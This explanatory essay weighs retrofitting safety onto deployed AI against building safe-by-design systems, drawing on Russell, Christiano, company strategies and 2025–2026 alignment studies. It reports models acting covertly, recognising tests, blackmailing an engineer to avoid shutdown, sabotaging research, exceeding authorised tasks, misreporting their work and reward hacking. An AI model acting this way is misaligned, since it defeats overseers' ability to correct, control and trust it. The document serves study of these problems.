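# Should AI safety work target the systems being deployed or an ideal safe design?

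## What is the choice between making AI safe and making safe AI?

AI safety is the field of research on preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, count any project with that aim as part of the field, whether it concerns today's chatbots or far more capable future systems. People in the field disagree about what they should be making safe. Many work on the models that companies now build and sell, because those will affect people. Others think the method used to build these models is flawed, and would rather work on a different kind of AI whose safety they can argue for from the start.

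Deception is one example. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 acted covertly about 13% of the time in controlled tests. Researchers then trained it to consult written principles against deception and covert action before it acted, and the rate fell to 0.4%. They cautioned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the fall may be partly due to the model becoming better at recognising a test. A company that works this way also has to decide what to do when a new model comes out worse. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what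 it had done.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) starts with a safe design rather than with deployed systems. It argues for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would only make predictions. Training would reward accuracy and honesty, and the system would have no stake in the effects of its predictions, so it should have no reason to deceive anyone.

The o3 researchers were improving part of a deployed system, meaning an AI model in use together with the tools, permissions, monitoring and people around it. Scientist AI is an ideal safe design, a proposed way of building AI that would be safe because of its structure rather than any later correction.

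### How companies build current models

Nearly all leading models are built with one method, the current paradigm. Developers first train a large neural network to predict human data, then use trial and error to make it good at tasks and to make it behave as they want. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Developers don't write the resulting rules by hand, so nobody can simply read them afterwards.

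The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful content. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is largely why companies are reluctant to start again with another design.

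Post-training then shapes the pretrained network. Developers may show it examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic check can score mathematics and code. Scores for manners, honesty and refusals usually come from human preferences or a written standard, and this part of post-training is often called alignment training. It aims to prevent misalignment, in which a system acts towards ends its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "alignment values training", followed by tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, or behaves differently because it is being evaluated.

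AI systems released to the public include more than a model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers add guardrails, which can block an output or action before it takes effect. They also add software that lets the model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and people call the result an agent. After release, developers monitor and update the system.

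A retrofit is a safety improvement to a design that already exists or is in use. OpenAI made several in the summer of 2026, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation of its computers, expanded monitoring and tightened its alignment requirements. It did not change its method of building the model.

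The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and safeguard their most advanced models, particularly the ones they use only internally. Any outsider who judges the current paradigm, favorably or unfavorably, therefore has only partial evidence.

### Russell's phrase

The slogan comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose article is titled "Make AI safe or make safe AI?". The wording goes back at least to December 2023, when it appeared in the title of a podcast interview with Russell, Metacast's *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI* (2023). In *AI*, a talk to fellow researchers, Russell (2024) called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. People who talk that way assume that somebody hands them an AI system and their job is to make it harmless. Russell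 compared this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and humans having to make its contents safe, whatever they are. The alternative is to build systems that are "safe by construction", ideally so well understood that they need no testing.

The slogan rests on an argument that training probably gives language models something like human goals. Developers train models to reproduce human behaviour, and humans pursue goals, so the simplest way for a model to imitate them is to have something like goals itself. The model would then pursue those goals on its own behalf instead of helping people achieve theirs. Russell's example was the chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. In Russell's view, companies have therefore chosen a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, and then told regulators that requiring such statements is asking too much.

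The spaceship comparison captures how little developers understand about the inside of a trained network, but it understates how much they control. They choose the data, the scoring and the permissions, and they can retrain the model. The point about imitation rests on plausibility, and it covers less of the process than it did in July 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that, since the start of 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. More reinforcement learning does not help Russell's opponents much, though, because it brings back an older worry he raised in the same talk, that a machine might very effectively pursue a fixed objective that is slightly wrong.

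One alternative Russell offered was a machine that is uncertain what people want and therefore defers to them, though he said such machines were not yet ready to replace ChatGPT or Gemini. He also offered systems built from components that engineers understand, and programs that only draw valid mathematical conclusions.

The choice predates the slogan. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) collected plans for building safe AI within the current machine learning paradigm, and distinguished them from the search for a fundamentally different approach whose foundations would make safety easier. Researchers call the first kind of work prosaic alignment, which means getting AI built with known techniques to do what people want, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

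### Removing a hazard and guarding against it

Engineers in other industries make a similar distinction. Inherent safety comes from removing a hazard from the design, while an added safeguard leaves the hazard in place and protects people from it. Engineers usually prefer to remove the hazard if possible, then to guard against it, then to warn people about it, and only then to rely on training the operator. A factory that cleans parts with a flammable solvent could switch to a cleaner that does not burn. If it can't, it can enclose the process and ventilate the room, put up signs, and teach the staff what to do. Measures further down the list depend more on equipment working and people paying attention.

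Parts of this carry over to AI easily. A system without internet access cannot break into other computers over the internet. An output filter is a guard, a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes is a warning, and a course for the people who supervise an agent is operator training.

Alignment training is harder to classify, and much of the disagreement depends on how it is classified. If it removes a model's tendency to deceive, it has removed a hazard, even though it did so late. If it only suppresses deception in situations that resemble the training, the hazard remains and the training is only a guard against it. The fall in o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% is compatible with both readings, especially since the model may have recognised some of the tests.

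Guards also raise the problem of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safety measures at once. Two filters give less protection than they seem to if the same trick fools both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques. It also explains that inherently safe AI is hard to achieve because neural networks are highly non-linear statistical models, often of chaotic processes such as human behaviour, which makes it difficult to prove anything about their safety. Most projects that aim for safety by design therefore either avoid neural networks or make assumptions that depart a long way from the standard recipe. The paper also points out that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail on any agent, however its developers had built it. An ideal safe design could then be retrofitted to somebody else's system.

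Safety is difficult to check under either approach. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, calls for safety to be a "first-class design objective", on a level with accuracy. According to the report, testing gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification, which means mathematical proof about a system's behaviour, does give one, but it works poorly for large systems and for properties that depend on meaning. Monitoring a system in use is difficult because there is often no correct answer to compare its output with. The workshop participants also did not settle on a single definition of safety, and an engineer has to be able to say what a hazard is in order to remove it.

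The alignment tax is the extra expense or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an agent that might be slower because it explains its reasoning in a form people can read. The tax can also be zero or negative. For example, models that write out their reasoning step by step perform better and are easier to oversee. The size of the tax may determine whether a company with competitors adopts a safer design.

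Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it unfortunate that people increasingly treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They want researchers to judge work on bias, misinformation and privacy, like work on catastrophes, by the harm it prevents. They seem right about what the field should cover. Their argument doesn't undermine the order of preference, which ranks ways of dealing with a given hazard and leaves open which hazards matter.

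### A scale between the two

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two research paradigms, "Make AI Safe" and "Make Safe AI". "Make AI Safe" covers the work developers do after they have a model, which includes alignment training, guardrails, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its faults. The paper considers this work effective against known risks but reactive, brittle and expensive. "Make Safe AI" covers designs that are safe by construction, such as Scientist AI and systems with formal guarantees. The paper criticizes these too, arguing that no designer can foresee every risk in an open-ended world.

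They then describe five levels of "Make Safe AI", which turn the contrast into something more like a ladder.

| Level | What keeps the system safe | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment | Training that brings behaviour roughly into line with what developers want | Example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| 2. Intervention | Oversight that can halt unsafe behaviour | Output monitoring, interruption, inspection of the model's internal workings |
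| 3. Mimetic reflection | The model's own reasoning about risk, which it learns by imitating safe behaviour | Simulating outcomes, asking what would happen otherwise |
| 4. Evolutionary reflection | Safety mechanisms that keep adapting as capabilities and surroundings change | Continual learning from attacks and from use |
| 5. Verifiable reflection | Safety reasoning that rests on mathematical proof | Formal specifications combined with learning |

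The bottom two levels consist largely of techniques that the same paper puts under "Make AI Safe". Under this scheme, a developer can start with ordinary alignment training and move up the levels, whereas Russell wants the developer to start with something else.

Their own proposal, safe-by-coevolution, is to develop safety and capability together. It builds on the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", under which progress should follow the diagonal on a chart of capability against safety. A system that stays below the line is dangerous, and one above it may be holding back innovation unnecessarily. The diagonal is meaningful only if the two scores share a scale, and it isn't clear that benchmark scores do. In the proposed design, a fast model filters inputs and outputs, and a slower one reasons about harder cases. An automated attacker and a verifier search for failures, and experience from real use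 feeds back into all four components.

Let A(t) be the system at development step t, and let M be the set of conditions under which it counts as safe. Sun and colleagues assume that the system is in M at some step t₀, and that an update process C exists such that whenever A(t) is in M, the next version, A(t+1) = C(A(t)), is too. By induction, every version from t₀ onwards is safe.

The induction is valid, but nearly all of the dispute is about the second assumption, that the update process always preserves safety. People on both sides would like to have such a process, but attacking a model reveals only the faults that the attacker can find. Under the paper's plan for failures, if a system crosses a limit, developers halt it, redefine the safety margin and rebuild from a version they have verified. That works for failures that someone notices and can reverse, but Sun and colleagues themselves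 warn that a single catastrophic failure might be irreversible.

It is also debatable how different this design is from current systems. The slow model at the centre would be a leading foundation model, a product of the current paradigm, and would form its own goals under supervision. Scientist AI's designers proposed it to avoid such goals, so two groups can both say "make safe AI" and mean nearly opposite things.

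### Effort, building and deployment

The choice involves at least three questions: where researchers should spend their effort, which systems anyone should build, and which systems companies may deploy. People often argue about these as if they were one decision, but the answers can differ.

Where effort should go depends partly on what others are already doing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found two papers on safety by design, which it defines as work on alternative paradigms that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). A researcher might take that as a reason to enter a neglected area, or as a sign that people close to the technology see little promise there. *Science of Safe AI* suggests another explanation, that industry gives safety less attention because it is hard to turn into revenue.

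The decision to build a system depends on the alternatives and the harm a failure would cause, while the decision to deploy it depends on the evidence for that system in a particular use. Developers can present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was about deployment and did not itself mean giving up the method that had produced the model.

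A researcher can work on the safety of current models, because companies are going to use them, and still favour a ban on building stronger ones. Another can devote a career to an ideal safe design that may be decades away and have no objection to today's chatbots in low-stakes work. Russell also combines positions. In the 2024 talk, he urged research on new designs but also asked for "red lines" that would bind any developer, whatever the design. The developer would have to show in advance that a system will not, for example, copy itself without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. As a backup, Russell wanted two added safeguards, a violation detector that nobody can remove and an off switch.

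The same finding can also matter differently to each question. Evidence that safety training often fails would be a fairly direct argument against deploying a model where mistakes could do serious harm. It would be much less help in deciding where to spend effort, since a researcher could reasonably respond by working harder on that training or by giving up on it.

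## Why work on the systems that will actually be built?

In November 2016, Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for focusing safety research on ordinary machine learning. He was then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, and later ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models. His argument starts from the possibility that companies will use current methods to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most mental work about as well as a skilled person. It does not assume that these methods are good, or even that anyone can make them safe.

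### Christiano's argument

Christiano called an AGI "prosaic" if it could reproduce human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Researchers would build it from the kinds of learning algorithm they already had, using far more computing power and data and a good deal of tinkering. He put the chance of this above 10%, mainly because learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years against approaches that require an understanding of how thinking works.

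Christiano thought even ten per cent was enough, because nobody knew how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning can make a system pursue a goal that is easy to measure, such as profit. He imagined an automated company that pursued profit so well that it outcompeted human firms, influenced governments and extorted its rivals, until neither its owners nor the law could control it.

Christiano also thought researchers could start work immediately, because if AGI comes from known techniques, they already have a rough version of the system they need to align. He conceded that having the finished system might make them several times more efficient. But he did not think it would show them how to proceed if they had no idea before, since the approaches available at the time depended little on details such as the network's architecture.

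He put an upper limit on how much more valuable work would be if researchers waited to learn those details. Suppose the most likely version of some crucial detail has probability p and, at worst, work on one version is useless for all the others. A researcher who works on the most likely version today does useful work with probability p, while one who waits until the detail becomes clear does useful work for certain. An hour of work after waiting is therefore at most 1/p times as valuable as an hour today. If the most likely of several network designs has a 25% chance, the factor is at most four, and it is smaller if some of the work carries over. The limit applies on average, so a researcher who guesses wrong may still produce nothing useful. The argument also requires the true version to be among the possibilities considered, which is more or less true by definition for prosaic AGI.

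Timing is another reason to work on these systems. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if powerful AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If AI arrives soon, it is also more likely to be built with known techniques. If, for illustration, the chance of early arrival is 20%, the early scenarios count for 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the later ones for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the value of today's work lies in the early ones. Christiano offered the factor of ten only as a rule of thumb based on diminishing returns.

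He expected some of the benefit to remain even if AGI needed a new idea, because whatever people built would probably still use many of the same techniques.

### MIRI's objection

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence and would be in deep trouble if they built AGI without it. If they were right, work on aligning current techniques would be close to wasted.

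Christiano replied that "this problem can't be solved" is a very hard claim to establish, because it covers every solution anyone might ever think of. It resembles the claim that nobody can break into a particular computer system. He thought the arguments for infeasibility fell far short of establishing such a claim, so nobody should be confident in them.

His other reply was that if the problem is infeasible, people badly need to find out. They could not then expect to catch up on alignment quickly after building AGI, and avoiding catastrophe would depend on developers coordinating. AI researchers would probably also want strong evidence of infeasibility before seriously considering another way of building AI, and trying hard to solve the problem is one way to get it.

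The point about impossibility claims seems right, though doubts about an impossibility argument give little reason to expect success. The other reply depends on failure being visible. A clear demonstration that alignment can't be done would change minds, but it seems at least as likely that alignment will prove possible but slow and expensive, or that the techniques will look good on each model until they fail on one. Neither outcome would give Christiano the clear result he wanted to show other researchers.

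Christiano and MIRI disagreed partly about what would count as success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. Someone who needs a guarantee will reject many partial measures that Christiano would accept. Christiano also expected AI that resembles current systems to be easier to align than MIRI did.

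MIRI also had a research agenda for machine learning. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems, and many of these areas already interested mainstream researchers. The agenda also required that solutions still work on systems much more capable than today's. They should not depend on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a particular strategy. For example, a safety test that works only while the model does not recognise it as a test would not qualify.

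### How the prediction has fared

Christiano's guess about techniques has held up well. Today's leading systems use neural networks and reinforcement learning, which researchers already had in 2016, but on a vastly larger scale. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, dates from 2017 and was arguably a necessary new idea, though it was a better network to train rather than a new account of intelligence. He was less right about the order of events. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to superhuman systems, but for several years most of the progress came from pretraining on human text. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important.

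In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* found no rival, mature or new, that came close to the current paradigm. The paper defines that paradigm broadly, to include the growth of computation and data, the use of learning and search, and any improvement in algorithms that makes these more efficient. Its examples of something outside the paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and human minds copied onto computers. Because AI systems could change a great deal within so broad a paradigm, and a safety technique may not survive those changes, the paradigm's continuation is weaker support for today's retrofits than it first appears.

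Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, is a prominent dissenter. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that another age of research would begin in 2026. In the interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that people learn far more robustly than models do, and from far fewer examples. He suspects that models lack some basic principle of learning, because people learn this way even in mathematics and programming, for which evolution cannot have prepared them.

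A year later, the current paradigm still produces the strongest models, and they have kept improving quickly. Sutskever could still be right about the missing principle. But Christiano's argument required only a 10% chance that current methods are enough, and that chance now looks considerably higher.

### Adoption and the alignment tax

A safe design protects people only if developers use it. If researchers proved that a new kind of AI was safe but every large company carried on with the old kind, the proof would have no effect on the danger.

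*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives several reasons why a new paradigm would struggle. The paper uses them to predict what companies will build, but they apply equally to a design chosen mainly for its safety. Companies have bought chips and data centres to suit the current method, and the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Changing the method could waste much of that investment. Engineers have also trained for the current method. Coursera, an online teaching company, had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023. And as long as the current method keeps producing results, an unproven one looks like a slow and risky investment.

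The authors mention one consideration on the other side, that rising costs increase the reward for finding a cheaper method, but they expect it to matter less. They also work for Google, which has invested heavily in the current method. When the people who predict that everyone will keep using a method also help decide what gets built, their prediction is partly self-fulfilling, though that doesn't make it wrong.

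The alignment tax makes safe systems less likely to be adopted because it puts the people who use them at a disadvantage. In 2016, Christiano imagined an agreement among all developers to use only handicapped systems that people can control. Any developer could gain an advantage by breaking the agreement, and if AI is very powerful, even a few who did so might quickly overtake the honest majority. In 2021, he described the same pressure on users in an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. If delegating to AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who dislike the results have no comparable alternative, and opting out becomes a hard coordination problem.

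Christiano wanted the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned, to be close to zero. He was looking for a method that would take whatever developers had produced, including their hardware, network designs and training algorithms, and turn it into an aligned system that could compete with the original. If a project costs C and alignment adds T(C), then T(C)/C should fall towards zero as C grows. For example, if T(C) were the square root of C, a project costing 10,000 units would need 100 more for alignment (1%), and a project costing a million would need 1,000 more (0.1%). A careful company could easily afford that. Nobody has found such a method, and Christiano suspected that none exists for some kinds of AI.

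Regulation could change the calculation. A developer loses much less by adopting an expensive safe design if its competitors have to adopt it too.

### When would an ideal design be the better bet?

The benefit of safety work depends heavily on whether developers adopt it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI is 20% without further safety work. Suppose also that retrofits to current systems would cut the risk to 16%, and that developers are 90% likely to adopt them. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 percentage points.

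An ideal safe design would cut the risk by 18 points, to 2%, if developers adopted it. If the probability of adoption is q, the expected reduction is 18q points, which exceeds the retrofit's 3.6 only if q is above 20%. Below that, the retrofit reduces expected risk more, even though it removes only a fifth of the risk and the ideal design would remove nine tenths.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the retrofits stop working on stronger systems. Their expected gain falls to 1.8 points, and the design has the higher expected gain if its chance of adoption is above 10%. People who agree on the design's merits can still disagree about whether to work on it, because they expect the retrofits to last for different lengths of time.

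The probability of adoption also depends on whether somebody finishes the design in time, whether it works as intended, and whether companies choose it. If the first two each have a 50% chance, and companies would choose a finished and working design with 60% probability, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%. At 15%, working on the ideal design would be worse than working on retrofits that last, but better than working on retrofits that have an even chance of failing.

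These figures compare whole research programmes. One more researcher might still do more good on a neglected design, even when the programme as a whole is expected to do less good. The field can also pursue both approaches.

### Finding faults in use

Another argument for working on deployed systems is that people learn about faults by using things. Patel told Sutskever that he couldn't think of another engineering discipline in which people had made the final product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often per mile than decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

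Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, favours working on current models but is more cautious about comparing AI to aviation. He gives his own views, not his employer's, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on Windows on Theory. Barak notes that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. AI, he writes, might go from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in a decade. Aviation safety also has a single outcome to track, a safe landing, while a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

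After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreck and manufacturers can change the next plane. Such feedback is much less useful for AI if the failure is irreversible or the system hides the failure.

OpenAI has had this kind of feedback recently. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers failures that OpenAI observed when it deployed models that work for long periods, and the safeguards it improved as a result. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a post with findings and commitments after unauthorised model activity affected Australian government websites. So getting this feedback can harm people who never agreed to take part.

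The argument supports gradual release more than it supports any particular design. A company could also release a Scientist AI gradually and learn from its faults, although the current paradigm has the advantage of already having users.

### The companies' strategies

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. Its statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to imagine AGI as a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practise for the moment, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current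 one. It adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may restrict a riskier model to trusted users or a constrained setting.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out and describes the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced. He adds that iterative deployment is not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods in which the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going any further.

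Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, has accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports his complaint that *How we think about safety and alignment* subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has identified a gap in the reasoning, because even if progress is gradual, that doesn't mean the burden of proof should fall on those who want to withhold a model.

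Google DeepMind describes its strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* as "anytime", meaning that developers could put it in place at short notice. The authors find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into current training and deployment. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They would first train the model to be aligned, using other AI to help people judge its behaviour. In case that fails, they would also monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee it does not trust.

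The authors state clearly what this depends on. If progress within the current paradigm stalls, much of their research will matter less, but there will also be less danger. If a different paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer fit and they will have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach. They also assume that capability will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computation grow gradually. If it did, tests on one generation of models would be of little use for predicting the next.

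They leave some problems for later, including superintelligence and goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it forms new concepts during use. One reason was that models were still poor at learning new skills on the fly, as measured by ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Leading models have since nearly solved those puzzles and a harder second set, so goal drift may need attention earlier than expected.

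Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. According to Patel, Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that weaker systems give the public time to get used to AI and prepare for what follows. The argument about who leads is the most contentious of the three, because people disagree about whether safety-minded companies reduce the danger or prolong it.

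### Sutskever, Barak and Nanda

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. It planned a "straight shot", building a superintelligence without first selling weaker products. Sutskever told Patel that this would keep the company out of commercial competition and the difficult trade-offs it brings. But he also said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". Powerful AI is very hard to imagine, even for most people who work on it, and he thinks reading an essay about it has far less effect than seeing it at work.

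Sutskever hedged about whether this would change the company's plans, but said that any plan would involve gradual release and that the only question was what to release first. Even the superintelligence he envisions would start out like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. He has therefore moved towards the argument from feedback, but he still does not support prosaic alignment, because he thinks current models lack something basic.

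Barak is much closer to Christiano. He expects future AI to consist largely of scaled-up versions of current models, so he thinks lessons from current models will carry over, and he doubts any safety method that shows no sign of working on them. An ideal safe design would struggle to pass this test because it usually isn't meant to work on current models. The test is also only as reliable as his prediction.

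Barak also does not expect one brilliant idea, from a person or an automated researcher, to solve the problem. He compares AI safety to computer security, which relies on many layers of defence and on infrastructure that takes years to build. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. A late discovery about alignment would similarly be of little use to developers who had not already built monitoring, collected data and worked out how to update their systems. Barak wants companies to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computation to safety at all times. He opposes leaving the work to a special effort just before AGI, because he does not think AGI will arrive at a clear moment.

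Google DeepMind's interpretability team has applied similar reasoning to its own research. Interpretability means explaining why a model behaves as it does, often by examining the activity inside its network. The team used to hope for a nearly complete account of how such networks function, but in December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had given up that aim. They now choose a goal that would help AGI go well, then measure their progress toward it with a "proxy task" on a current model. They start with the simplest method available and try complicated ones only if it fails.

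Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The researchers improved the tools' technical scores but learned little about whether the tools were useful. They learned far more when they set concrete tasks. For instance, they had predicted that detectors built with these tools would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

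Nanda and colleagues' preferred example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in existing tests because it was good at recognising them. Researchers used a simple technique to suppress that recognition inside the network, without fully understanding the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. People had speculated for years about models behaving differently when they recognise a test, but according to Nanda and colleagues nobody had seen more than minor signs of this before 2025, so there had been little to experiment on.

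The team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models. If AGI turns out to be very different, they expect researchers who habitually study the latest models to adapt. Where current models are a poor stand-in for future ones, the team would usually rather wait. They apply the adoption argument to their own tools as well: "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it."

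In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that large parts of the field no longer aspire to solve misalignment. The reader was mainly criticizing other kinds of work, such as testing models and forecasting, but saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction. The reader feared that younger researchers would give up on understanding intelligence before they knew what they were giving up. Another reader answered that some people believe partial measures can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. Neither reader estimated how much risk partial measures remove, and the comparison with an ideal design depends heavily on that number.

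## How well does safety training on current models hold up?

A deployed agent will meet far more situations than developers can train it for, so safety training that fixes only the cases it covers leaves most of the risk in place. In 2026, researchers tested whether safety training also works in situations it didn't cover. Some techniques carried over surprisingly well, but OpenAI also had a series of incidents in which agents did things that safety training is supposed to prevent.

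### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic. In 2025, its researchers found that models from across the industry, including Anthropic's then-leading Claude 4 family, sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced this behaviour and which remedies worked outside the test.

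They think the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which was almost all ordinary chat. That had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. In situations the training had not covered, the model seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, which included a good deal of science fiction about badly behaved AI. One test fits this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a random name than when it was called Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

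The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They measured its average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
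| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in near copies of the test helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the answers in those examples also discussed the ethics of the situation. To get such answers, the researchers gave an extra instruction to the model that wrote them, then deleted the instruction before training.

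In the advice data, the user is the one who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI only gives advice. These conversations look much less like the test, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

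The advice data also helped more outside the three scenarios. The model trained on it had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader automated audit, whereas training on near copies of the test did not improve results on measures the researchers had held back. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of direct training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

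They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. That is a large improvement from material so unlike the test, but 19% is still a high rate.

Both results suggest that alignment training can change something fairly general in a model, so its effects aren't always limited to familiar situations. But although Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic tests, Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out other situations in which it would cause harm. They also do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (exploit flaws in the scoring to get a high score).

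The improvements may also not last through later training. They survived reinforcement learning in a small model, but the researchers used only tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Companies also use reinforcement learning heavily to make models better at coding and other difficult work, which could push a model's behaviour in a different direction.

### Repeating the success elsewhere

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about the developer's specification for model behaviour. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. This supports Kutasov's findings, but the two teams overlap, so it is not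 an independent replication.

OpenAI got weaker results with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on documents about aligned AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's results, but it shows that the method's success depends on details researchers have not yet identified.

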